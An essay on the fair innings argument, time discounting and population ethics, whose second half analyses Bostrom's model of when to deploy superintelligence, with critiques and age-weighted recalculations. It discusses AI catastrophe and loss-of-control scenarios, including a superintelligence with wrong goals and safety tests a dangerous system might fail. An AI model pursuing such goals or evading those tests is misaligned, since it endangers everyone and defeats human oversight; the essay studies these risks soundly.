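Lifetime priority is separate from discounting for time. If two men each live for 70 healthy years, one born a century after the other, lifetime priority gives an extra year the same weight for both. But pure time discounting gives the later man's year less weight simply because it comes later. Stern (2020) recalls that the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey condemned discounting "future enjoyments" as "ethically indefensible".

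The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Tjalling Koopmans's argument for the other side. If infinitely many generations will follow us, no method that treats them all equally can rank every possible sequence of better and worse lives. Adding up their well-being often fails, because two endless sequences of good lives can both have an infinite total. Stern avoids the difficulty by assuming a finite population. This seems enough for most health policy, since a government choosing between two vaccines does not need to rank infinite futures.

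Uncertainty about survival is a better reason to discount future benefits. If each year carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, a benefit due in a century has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching anyone. Someone who cares equally about every generation can accept this discount.

The table compares the size of these effects, using invented figures except for the 3.5 per cent, which is NICE's usual discount rate.

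| Reason for counting a later gain for less | Assumption | Weight on a gain in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Later people live longer | 90 years instead of 70, exponent 1 | 0.78 |
| Later people live longer | 90 years instead of 70, exponent 2 | 0.60 |
| Nobody may be alive to benefit | 0.1% risk a year | 0.90 |
| The gain comes later | 3.5% a year | 0.03 |

A conventional discount rate therefore matters far more over a century than lifetime priority does. In *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Robinson (1990) warned that serious long-term efforts to promote public health would fail cost-benefit tests at the rate the US government then required. He found no consensus on a fair rate and noted that philosophers supported discounting with economic arguments that economists rejected.

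An analyst can combine these reductions if each has a different reason. Longer lives and the risk of catastrophe together give a weight of 0.78 × 0.90, or 0.70. But applying two reductions for the same reason counts it twice. Suppose an agency discounts future health at 0.25 per cent a year because it expects later people to live longer. Over a century, this reduces the weight to 0.78. If the agency then applies an equity weight of 0.78 for the same reason, the combined weight is about 0.6. An exponent of 2 would give the same weight, so the agency has unintentionally doubled the exponent.

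The same mistake is possible with survival. If a woman of 20 has an 80 per cent chance of living to benefit from a treatment at 70, her expected QALYs already include that chance. Reducing them by another fifth because she might not live that long would count the risk twice.

### Is someone who dies at 80 cheated?

Williams wrote that people who miss a normal span of health have been cheated. Suppose a normal life lengthens to 100 years, or to 500, and a woman dies at 80. On a fixed reading of the fair innings, with the span set at 70 years, she has had her share however long other people live. On a comparative reading, she is entitled to as long a life as people around her normally get, so she is 20 years short in the first case and 420 in the second.

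Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2017), in *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, point out that life expectancy changes over generations. The world then had 125 million people aged 80 or over, and the United Nations projected that the number would triple by 2050. Hazra and colleagues think increasing longevity supports a stronger stance against ageism. Longer lives are a good reason not to keep a cut-off at 70 merely because that was once a normal lifespan, but they are a weaker reason to ignore age, because a patient of 85 has had sixty more years than a patient of 25 whatever the average lifespan is.

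A defender of a fixed span might base it on biology, as Callahan did with his natural lifespan. But the biological limit seems to depend on ageing, and medicine may be able to slow ageing. Han and de Magalhães (2026) report in *The ethics case for longevity science* that recent research shows that ageing is malleable. Wareham (2012) describes in *Towards Longer Lives* experiments in which sharply restricting calories lengthened rodents' lives by up to 60 per cent, though he considered the evidence for a similar effect in humans far from conclusive. If treatment can keep moving the limit, biology does not set an age at which everyone has had enough life. A health service could then no longer refuse someone treatment on the ground that she has outlived her natural span.

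An alternative approach fixes what a life should contain and lets the number of years vary. Masny (2022), in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, argues that justice requires giving everyone enough opportunity for a complete life, one with satisfactory achievements, relationships, contributions to society, recognition and pleasure. Seventy or eighty years may be enough for a prosperous professional but too few for a warehouse worker who cannot afford to study, pursue a project and raise children at the same time. Twenty more healthy years would let her do these things one after another. Masny concludes that justice gives us a reason to develop treatments that extend healthy life and to offer them to everyone.

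Masny considers the objection that the standard for a complete life would rise as people lived longer. He replies that a life of only ten or twenty years with very few achievements and relationships is a tragedy, so we do not lower the standard to fit a short life. This is a good objection to measuring people by their own lifespans, but it does not quite refute the comparative reading, which measures them by the lifespans of others. A better test is a society in which an incurable disease kills everyone at 20. Nobody there gets less than the normal span, but they all still die terribly young, which suggests that the comparative reading leaves something out.

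The comparative reading is more persuasive when a treatment exists and some people cannot get it. Wareham imagines a drug that slows ageing. Without it, a person has 65 healthy years and then 15 at a health weight of 0.5, or 72.5 QALYs. With it, she has 80 healthy years and then 20 at 0.5, or 90 QALYs. At £1 a day for 80 years, the drug would cost about £1,670 per QALY gained, far below NICE's usual limit.

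Wareham compares several ways of distributing such a drug. Leaving it to the market would widen the gap between rich and poor. An enforceable ban would stop that gap from growing, but only by denying people a benefit, and it would leave present inequalities in place. Providing the drug to everyone through health services would help many people who now die early, since heart disease and cancer cause more than half of deaths before 65 in Europe. But it would also take some people well past a normal span. Wareham therefore thinks that a health service that applies the fair innings strictly should provide the drug unequally. A gradual weight also supports unequal provision, but without a cut-off. At an exponent of 1, the extra 17.5 QALYs count about 1.4 times as much for someone who would otherwise have 50 as for someone who would otherwise have 72.5.

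If most people took the drug, it would create a new norm, and someone who missed out would fall short of it. She would have a real complaint about access if the service had refused her what it gave to others like her, but that complaint does not depend on 72.5 QALYs being too few. If a rare gene stopped the drug from working for her, she would be unlucky, but it would be odd to say that anyone had cheated her.

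In Williams's own formula, the fair innings moves with average health. In the earlier example of two groups that expect 70 and 50 QALYs, it was 58.3. If everyone's health doubled, it would rise to 116.7, and at an exponent of 2 the weight for a person who gets 80 QALYs would rise from 0.53 to 2.13. The health service could then spend more on her, but her priority relative to other patients would not change.

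Between generations, however, an agency's choice of norm matters a great deal. If it measures people who live for 70 years against a norm of 70, and people who live for 90 against a norm of 90, everyone has a weight of 1 and the figure of 0.78 no longer applies. Later people have a smaller claim only if we measure both generations against the same norm. Using the same norm seems right for anyone who cares how much life people get, since a person has no less life when others live longer.

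The choice of exponent becomes important if lives grow very long, for example because advanced AI speeds up medical research. Extending one life from 80 years to 500 counts about 1.3 times as much as extending another from 20 to 80 if the exponent is 1, but only 0.28 times as much if it is 2.

### People who may never exist

Only someone who lives can have a claim to a fair innings. A woman who dies at 20 has missed out on most of a normal life, but if her parents had never met, nobody would have missed out. If a life is valued by the logarithm of its length, treating her non-existence as a life of zero years has absurd results. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so creating a baby who lived for a week would take priority over saving any number of 20-year-olds.

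The problem arises in practice because longer lives may leave room for fewer people. In the early 1990s, the philosopher Peter Singer argued against developing a hypothetical life-extension drug because, in his scenario, it would not produce the greatest sum of happiness over time. In a 2009 piece for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Russell Blackford replied that the sum of happiness was the wrong test. He asked which policy would be more benevolent, and concluded that the drug should be developed even if Singer's scenario were accurate.

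Suppose there is room for only one person at a time over the next 150 years. Without a life-extending drug, two people live in turn for 75 years each at an average health weight of 0.9, so each gets 67.5 QALYs and the total is 135. With the drug, the first person lives for all 150 years at an average weight of 0.8, for a total of 120 QALYs, and the second is never born. Someone who wants the largest total should prefer the two lives, but someone who counts only the person already alive should prefer the drug, which gives that person 52.5 more QALYs.

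Adding priority for shorter lives does not settle how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. If we measure each healthy life in years and add up the logarithms, two lives score 8.4 and one life scores 4.8. If we measure in centuries, two lives score −0.8 and one life scores 0.2. The ranking reverses, even though a change of units cannot make an outcome better or worse. This problem does not arise when both options contain the same number of people, because changing the units then changes both totals by the same amount.

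Ranking populations of different sizes also requires deciding how good a life must be for adding it to improve the world. The fair innings argument does not supply that level, and using the innings itself would imply that having a child who will enjoy sixty healthy years is bad. Williams's formula avoids the trouble with units because it is a kind of average, and it favours the one long life. But an average also falls whenever someone is born who will have a good life that is shorter than other people's.

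Andersen, Hauschild and Lauridsen (2025), in *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?*, come close to weighing longer lives against new ones. They argue that each person should have one fixed share of the environment's capacity, however long they live. If a share covers 80 years of ordinary consumption, someone who consumes at the same rate until 100 uses 1.25 shares. This resembles the fair innings argument, but that argument is about fairness among those who live, while Andersen and colleagues want as much health as possible within environmental limits. They think younger years usually contain more health, so making room for new people would increase the total. They leave open whether sustainability should take priority over health when the two conflict.

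The largest version of the question is how bad it would be if a sudden catastrophe killed everyone. Some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and on the fair innings argument, those who had lived least would have the strongest complaint. The argument gives no way to judge whether the absence of later generations would make the catastrophe worse.

On a person-affecting view, the absence of future people would not be a further harm, except to the extent that people now alive want their children and their work to have a future. This fits the common belief that a couple who decide against having a child wrong nobody. But a view that counts only people who already exist also gives no reason to avoid burying waste that will kill children in 2150. Widening the view to include anyone who will exist whatever we decide helps only partly, because large policies affect who meets whom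 and when they have children. After a century, few of the people born under one policy would also have been born under another.

On an impersonal view, we should judge an outcome by how good it is, even if different people would exist in it. This easily explains why the buried waste matters, and it can imply that the loss of all later generations is far worse than the eight billion deaths. The drawback is that creating a happy person may then be as good as greatly extending someone's life, which is how Singer could argue against the drug. Many people would find it hard to tell a woman of 75 that she must forgo another 75 good years so that someone else can be born.

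An impersonal view is compatible with the fair innings argument. If a vaccine would let children born in 2150 live to 70 instead of dying at ten, without changing how many are born, those children have the same claim to priority as children who would die at ten today.

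## Early or delayed AI when every life-year counts alike

Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, might kill everyone or cure the diseases that will otherwise kill us. Deploying it later gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the added safety against these deaths in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (version 1.0 as of August 2026). He takes a person-affecting view, so he counts only people who already exist, and in his basic models a year of life counts the same whoever gets it.

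Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers have made. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation she will soon die anyway. She could wait for a better surgeon, but she might die before one arrives.

### Deploying now or never

The simplest model compares deploying superintelligence now with never deploying it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30).

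He assumes that if deployment goes well, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. When the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years.

Let x be the catastrophe probability, the chance that deployment kills everyone alive. Deployment then raises life expectancy if:

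(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The limit varies little with age, from 96 per cent for someone with 60 years left to 99 per cent for someone with ten.

The limit depends heavily on assuming that medicine can stop ageing. If successful deployment gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but that reassures only people who already accept that superintelligence would halt ageing.

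The catastrophe probability also differs from the chance that people lose control of the system. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the highest acceptable chance of losing control could be above 97 per cent. But survivors might live in conditions worse than death, which his models leave out because they allow only positive quality weights.

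### How long to wait

A government or company could also deploy later, after more safety work. Bostrom's timing model uses four quantities:

- m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before deployment. For someone with 40 years left it is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful deployment, which is 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if deployment happens today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If it falls by 20 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.8), or 0.223.

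If deployment happens after t years, a person's expected remaining years are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before deployment. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until then by the chance that deployment goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The delay that makes the total as large as possible is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

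The fraction in square brackets is the factor by which the catastrophe probability must shrink before it is time to deploy. Dividing its logarithm by r gives the delay in years. If the fraction is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the catastrophe probability is 20 per cent today and falls by a fifth each year. For someone with 40 years left, the best time to deploy is in 3.2 years, when the risk has fallen by a factor of 2.04, to 9.8 per cent. In the first year of waiting, the risk drops by four percentage points, which outweighs the 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year. In the fourth year it drops by only two points, so further waiting soon does more harm than good.

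The best delay is shorter when safety progress is fast or slow than when it is moderate. In Bostrom's results for an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best delay is 2.6 years if the risk halves every year, eight months if it falls by 10 per cent a year, and zero if it falls by 1 per cent. With that initial risk, no constant rate of progress makes it worth waiting more than about 3.3 years. Waiting longer is worthwhile only if the initial risk is higher. If it is 80 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 13.8 years. One published figure looks like a mistake. For an initial risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, but its own formula gives 31.4.

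### The best delay at different ages

Bostrom observes that old people should prefer earlier deployment than young people, because they are more likely to die while waiting. The calculations in the table are not his, but they apply his formula to people with different prospects. They all assume an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a fifth each year.

| Person | Yearly risk of death, m₀ | Catastrophe probability at which to deploy | Best delay |
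|---|---|---|---|
| Old, ten years left | 10% | 31% | None |
| Average, 40 years left | 2.5% | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| Young, 60 years left | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.9 years |
| Young, with a more realistic risk in the near future | 0.5% | 1.9% | 10.6 years |

The last row is there because the model assumes a constant yearly risk of death until deployment, whereas real risks are low in youth and rise steeply later. How much life expectancy a short delay takes away depends on the chance of dying during it, so young people can wait longer than their life expectancy suggests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the risk of death that the model assumes for everyone after deployment, so waiting doesn't reduce her life expectancy for the next few years.

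The same problem affects the average. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the eight billion people alive. In his model, 2.5 per cent die each year, three times as many. Using 0.8 per cent instead raises the best delay for the population as a whole from 3.2 years to about eight. Because the people now alive will face higher risks as they age, the true figure would be slightly lower than eight years, but still more than double 3.2.

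### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

In the basic model, a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Successful deployment is then less than twice as good as never deploying, instead of 35 times as good, and the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

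Discounting has less effect on timing when safety improves quickly. In the example of a 20 per cent risk that falls by a fifth each year, it lengthens the best delay for the average person from 3.2 years to 3.7. If life after deployment would also be twice as good as life now, discounting instead shortens the best delay from 3.1 years to 1.5, because waiting postpones the better life. According to Bostrom, discounting favours later deployment if the only benefit is longer life, but earlier deployment if the improvement in quality is large enough.

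Bostrom also considers people for whom extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He represents this reluctance with a concave function based on studies of how people value length of life. On its own, the function lowers the 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent. It also makes the best delay longer. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the model already includes discounting and a doubled quality of life, the delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The concavity reflects each person's own attitude to risk and does not give priority to people who are worse off.

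### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once researchers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. He divides the wait into the time until AGI (AI at about human level) exists and a deliberate pause afterwards.

In one scenario, AGI is available now, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rate drops to 5 per cent a year. By then the risk has fallen to about 10.5 per cent.

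If AGI would otherwise take five years to arrive, it can be best to develop it sooner and then pause, because the burst of safety progress expected once researchers have the finished system would start earlier. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he assumed this burst without measuring it. If the finished system taught researchers little, there would be less reason to hurry.

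He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. It is then better to let the test results determine when to deploy than to fix a date in advance, with earlier deployment if the system keeps passing and later deployment if it keeps failing. This only helps if the people in charge are willing to postpone deployment when the results are bad.

### A deal in which 97 per cent die

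Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability could also represent the share of people who die at deployment. Suppose deployment is certain to kill a random 96 per cent of everyone alive, and the other 4 per cent will live for 1,400 years. The average is then 56 years, compared with 40 without deployment, so the go/no-go rule approves a policy that kills more than seven billion people. The rule would still approve deployment if 97 per cent died, because the average would be 42 years.

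Nearly everyone would reject this deal. A defender could say that nobody is proposing to deploy at such odds, and that under the timing model it is better to wait if the risk is falling fast enough. But in the main example, the average person should wait only until the risk falls to 9.8 per cent, and the equivalent deal would still kill nearly 800 million people so that the rest could live much longer.

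Another reply is that a gamble with everyone's life differs from a policy with certain victims. In the gamble, everyone lives or everyone dies, so nobody gets a long life while others lose theirs. That may make the gamble fairer than the deal, but it is worse in another way, because it could leave nobody to carry on. Each person's odds beforehand and life expectancy are the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the deal is plainly wrong must therefore deny that average life expectancy is enough to justify deployment.

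### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the paper replaces what people want with an estimate of their well-being. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after their death. He argues that it is a kind of paternalism to tell them they would want early deployment if they understood their own interests.

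Bostrom thinks that preferences based on concern for other people roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want advanced AI to arrive later for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandson might want it to arrive earlier for his grandmother's. Haggstrom replies that this covers only concern for people alive today. He also cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves that concern out.

Haggstrom also complains that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. When a reader raised a similar objection online, Bostrom answered that a surgeon can explain the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. Similarly, one can work out how a policy would affect people's interests without settling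 who should choose it.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not justify a company acting on the result. The consent requirement also has a problem, because people who die during a delay have not agreed to the delay either. Most of us think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to withhold a possible cure, although an 80-year-old may see less difference between the two. The common view supports asking for consent before deployment.

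### Life extension without superintelligence

The case for early deployment assumes that people will keep dying at present rates until superintelligence arrives. If ordinary medical research, perhaps helped by weaker AI, halved the annual risk of death, the best delay in the main example would rise from 3.2 years to 6.2. If it cut the risk to 1/1,400, deployment would add nothing to life expectancy, and the only remaining reason to deploy would be to improve people's quality of life.

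Bostrom accepts this. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might be reasonable to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today would live to benefit. But he doubts that death rates will fall quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

His doubts are reasonable for the next few years, but they are a weak basis for comparing deploying now with never deploying, because medicine would have a long time to improve without deployment. They also apply to his own optimistic case. A superintelligence might design a treatment for ageing in a week, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. If that took ten years, many of the oldest people would die even after a successful deployment.

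### People who do not exist yet

A person-affecting view ignores later generations, so it can favour gambles that few of us would defend in hindsight. Suppose that people in 1300 had been offered a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone. If they had 40 years left on average, taking the gamble would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 56 years, and we would almost certainly not exist. One reader of the paper thought that such examples make the approach an unsuitable basis for public decisions.

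Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. In earlier work, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. Haggstrom is not satisfied with separating the parts in this way, and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting half of the analysis first.

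The formula can give a rough idea of the other half. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, m₀ becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and m₁ becomes zero. With an invented figure of 0.1 per cent a year for m₀, and the same initial 20 per cent risk of catastrophe falling by a fifth each year, the best delay is about 17 years. By then the probability of catastrophe would be below half a per cent.

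In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called any such estimate very speculative. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which fits the difference between 17 years and 3.2 years. If a company's leaders are old or ill, their personal interests may favour deployment much earlier than humanity's interests do.

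### Delays proposed in 2026

The delays that people proposed in 2026 range from an "extra year or two", suggested by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, to a wait until 2040, suggested by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Waiting until 2040 would be a delay of 14 years if superintelligence could otherwise have been ready in 2026, and a shorter one if it would have come later. The table shows a person's expected remaining years under delays of two and 14 years, again with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a fifth each year.

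| Yearly risk of death | Deploy now | After 2 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,120 | 1,001 | 350 |
| 2.5% | 1,120 | 1,163 | 990 |
| 1.7% | 1,120 | 1,183 | 1,111 |
| 0.5% | 1,120 | 1,211 | 1,307 |

A two-year delay gives the average person nearly all the benefit of the best delay, which would bring 1,169 years. The oldest group would lose about a tenth of their expected years under the two-year delay and more than two-thirds under the longer one. Yet the longer delay is the best of the three options for someone whose yearly risk of death is 0.5 per cent.

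These figures assume that a delay goes as planned. Bostrom thinks a leading company could pause on its own only until its rivals caught up, which at present would take a few months. A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement, and he lists many ways that a pause of this kind could go wrong. Work might continue in secret or move to the military. Computing hardware might keep improving, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, in which case everyone now alive would die without the treatments they had been waiting for.

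## The same comparison with age weights

Adding up everyone's expected years counts a year for a woman of 80 the same as a year for a woman of 20. Under the fair innings argument, the younger woman's year counts for more, which could change the best date for deploying superintelligence. Bostrom considers giving priority to the worse off and expects this to bring the best date forward. People who are poor, ill or old have less to lose if deployment goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the ill may also die before deployment becomes safer.

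But old people may not be worse off in the relevant sense. A woman of 80 has little time left, but she has already lived four times as long as a woman of 20.

### Four ways to count a lifespan

Bostrom describes four ways length of life might affect how well off someone is. Each implies something different about whose interests should get extra weight.

| Measure | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best date |
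|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | People who will die soon, mostly the old | Earlier |
| Years already had | The young | Later |
| Total years | People whose whole lives will be shortest | Depends on the life table |
| Full cup | People who may die before about 70 | Much later |

Counting years remaining reflects the idea that being close to death is unfortunate. Bostrom does not reject this measure, but it can reverse the fair innings argument. Suppose a man of 90 will live to 94, and a woman of 20 has an illness that will kill her at 50. He has four years left and she has 30. If priority is inversely proportional to years remaining, a small benefit to him counts 7.5 times as much as the same benefit to her, even though his life will be 44 years longer than hers.

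Bostrom rejects counting the years people have already lived, because of his case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30. He adds that counting them would not necessarily make the best deployment date later than it would be if no one got priority. That measure gives extra weight to the young, but a prioritarian also gives extra weight to the poor and the sick, who may want early deployment.

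Bostrom argues that having younger populations doesn't make it easier for people in poor countries to wait, because people in rich countries still have more years left on average. For a short delay, however, what matters is how many people die during it. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, gives a life expectancy at birth of 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. Yet 7.5 in every 1,000 people die each year in Africa and 11.4 in Europe, because Europeans are older. A year's delay therefore deprives a larger share of Europeans of their chance of a very long life.

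Giving priority to people with shorter lives narrows this difference. If we weight each death by life expectancy at birth, with an exponent of 1 in Williams's formula, an African death counts 1.24 times as much as a European one, but Europe still has the greater loss per head. The losses are equal at an exponent of about 2. Poor people's lives could also improve more, which is a stronger reason to think that they would favour early deployment.

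### Today's death rates or tomorrow's

Bostrom finds total years a more plausible measure than years already had. Total years is also the measure closest to Williams's, but Williams's weights favour the young, while Bostrom thinks that in rich countries the same principle favours the old.

They disagree because they use different life tables. A period life table applies the death rates of a single year to every age, as if those rates would never change. On such a table, as in Williams's figures, expected total lifespan rises with age. A cohort life table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates they face at each age, so for people still alive it has to include a forecast. If medicine keeps improving, the young will benefit for longer, and their expected total lifespan can exceed that of the old.

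The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a rich country. In the first column of lifespans, death rates stay constant. In the others, medical progress adds one or three years to a person's life for each decade she still has ahead.

| Age now | No progress | One year per decade | Three years per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81 | 87 | 99 |
| 50 | 83 | 86 | 93 |
| 80 | 89 | 90 | 92 |

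Without progress, the 20-year-old has the shortest expected life and gets priority. Priority goes to the 50-year-old if progress is slow and to the 80-year-old if it is rapid. Bostrom expects a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at about 80, since people much older than that have already lived longer than a newborn can expect to. In this illustration, the lowest point is at 80 only if progress is fairly fast.

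He is less sure about poor countries. Many infants die there, so newborns have short expected lives. Expected lives are longer for young adults, shorter again for older adults, and long for the very old. He leaves open the combined effect of these differences.

A breakthrough in life extension would make the differences much larger. Suppose ordinary medicine will let people live to 200, starting 30 years from now. A woman of 80 will probably die at 89, while a woman of 20 will probably live to benefit. At an exponent of 1, the older woman's interests then count more than twice as much as the younger one's. Bostrom concludes that this would strengthen the case for early deployment. The breakthrough would also give the younger woman more reason to wait, because she could expect a long life without superintelligence. The two women's interests would therefore differ more.

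Medical progress also limits how far the formal results about age apply. Adler and colleagues proved that the young have priority over older people who face the same risks at each age. If death rates keep falling, someone born later faces lower risks at each age, so that condition no longer holds.

### Weights on persons

So far, each measure has given each person a single weight that multiplies every gain or loss she might have. These weights can only determine a compromise between the dates that suit different people.

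In Bostrom's timing model, each person's expected years rise until her own best date and fall afterwards. Everyone gains from waiting until the earliest of these dates, and everyone loses from waiting past the latest. The best date overall must lie between the two, however much weight we give each person.

The following figures use Bostrom's timing formula but are not his. Suppose the world contains only a woman of 80 with a 10 per cent yearly risk of death and a woman of 20 with a 0.5 per cent risk. The chance that deployment kills them both is 20 per cent today and falls by a fifth each year. The older woman should want deployment now, and the younger one should want it in 10.6 years.

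| Weight on the 20-year-old, relative to the 80-year-old | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.1 years |
| 4 | 4.5 years |

With equal weights, the compromise is close to the older woman's preferred date, because each year of waiting reduces her chance of reaching deployment by about a tenth. Weights that favour the young lengthen the delay, but even an enormous weight could not extend it beyond 10.6 years.

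The choice of life table makes little difference to the best delay here. At an exponent of 1, the younger woman gets about 10 per cent more weight if the totals assume no medical progress, and the best delay is six months. If they assume rapid progress, the older woman gets about 8 per cent more, and the best delay is two months. Bostrom may be right that priority for short lives favours the old, but on these figures that would hardly affect the date.

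Ex ante prioritarianism has the same limit. It can change whose interests matter most, but not which deployment date is best for each person, because the date that gives a person the highest expected lifetime also gives the highest value of g.

Using expected lifespans to set the weights has a further problem. Suppose the 20-year-old can expect to live to 99 and the 80-year-old to 92. Bostrom's reasoning about total years then treats the younger woman as better off. But if deployment goes wrong next week and kills them both, she will have lived 20 years and the older woman 80. Weights based on expected lifespans would still give the younger woman less priority, even though she had a quarter as much life.

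### Weights on years

Ex post prioritarians avoid this problem by applying g to the life each person actually gets in each outcome. If everyone is in full health, this is the same as multiplying each year by an age weight that falls steadily through life. If g is the logarithm, for example, a year at 80 counts a quarter as much as a year at 20. Unlike a weight on a person, age weights change how much she stands to gain or lose.

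Take the simple choice between deploying now and never deploying. Let v be the value of a whole life of a given length, and x the probability that deployment kills everyone. Deployment is better for someone if:

(1 − x) × v(life if it succeeds) + x × v(life if she dies now) > v(life without it)

The highest acceptable value of x is therefore:

[v(life if it succeeds) − v(life without it)] / [v(life if it succeeds) − v(life if she dies now)]

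Suppose the 20-year-old will die at 20 in a catastrophe, at 80 without deployment and at 1,420 if deployment succeeds. For the 80-year-old, the corresponding ages are 80, 89 and 1,480. With the logarithm, the younger woman's limit is:

(ln 1,420 − ln 80) / (ln 1,420 − ln 20) = 2.88 / 4.26 = 67%

The table gives the limits for several choices of v, treating each lifespan as certain. The last column applies to a society with one woman of each age.

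| Value of a life | Limit for the 20-year-old | Limit for the 80-year-old | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year alike | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Square root of lifespan | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Logarithm of lifespan | 67% | 96% | 79% |
| −1/lifespan | 24% | 89% | 37% |

Age weights lower the acceptable risk for both women, but much more for the younger one. She risks the years that count most, and many of the years she could gain come at ages when each counts for very little. The older woman risks only nine years, so even steep age weights leave her with good reason to gamble.

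Treating the long lifespans as certain makes the limits slightly too high. If people instead faced a constant yearly risk of 1/1,400 after deployment, some would die long before 1,400 years had passed. The 20-year-old's limit would then fall from 67 to 63 per cent with the logarithm, and from 24 to 21 per cent with −1/lifespan.

Each woman's best date changes less than the limit does. If the 20-year-old waits one more year, she runs a small risk of dying from an accident or an illness at 20, while deploying now exposes her to the risk of dying in a catastrophe at the same age. She would lose the same years either way, so reweighting them leaves the comparison between the risks almost unchanged. Her best delay rises from 10.6 years to only 10.8 with the logarithm, and to 11.2 with −1/lifespan.

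The compromise between the two women shifts further toward delay, because the younger one now has more to lose from an early death than the older one. The best delay for the pair was four months when every year counted equally. It is about a year and a half with the logarithm and about five years with −1/lifespan.

Age weights therefore matter most when the choice is between deploying at a high risk and never deploying, or when the young would gain from waiting and the old would lose heavily. They make little difference when a short delay would reduce the risk so quickly that people of nearly every age should want to wait.

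### Who dies during a delay

A delay kills mostly old people, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. StatisticsTimes (2025), using United Nations figures, puts deaths in 2024 at 62.39 million. That is roughly 0.76 per cent of the world population of about 8.2 billion.

By head count, then, a year's delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. A head count is a reasonable measure if successful deployment would give everyone about 1,400 more years, because someone who dies at 85 while waiting would then lose nearly as much as someone who dies at 15.

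The break-even figure is a little lower when the initial risk is high, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At an initial risk of 20 per cent, the risk has to fall by about 0.61 percentage points.

Someone who cares only about life before 70 will count the losses differently. The world's age structure is the starting point. Visic, in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, gives a median age of 31.1, with 24.1 per cent of people under 15 and 10.6 per cent aged 65 or over. Suppose the under-15s are on average 62 years short of 70, and people between 15 and 64 are on average 33 years short of it. The few years that people in their late sixties have left before 70 hardly affect the total. The average for the whole population is then:

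0.241 × 62 + 0.653 × 33 = 36.5 years

A catastrophe would therefore destroy about 300 billion years of life before 70.

For the deaths during a year's delay, suppose in round figures that 5 million are of small children, who lose 69 years each before 70, and 24 million are of older children and adults under 70, who lose 20 years each on average. The other 33 million are of people over 70. The total loss before 70 is:

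5 million × 69 + 24 million × 20 = 825 million years

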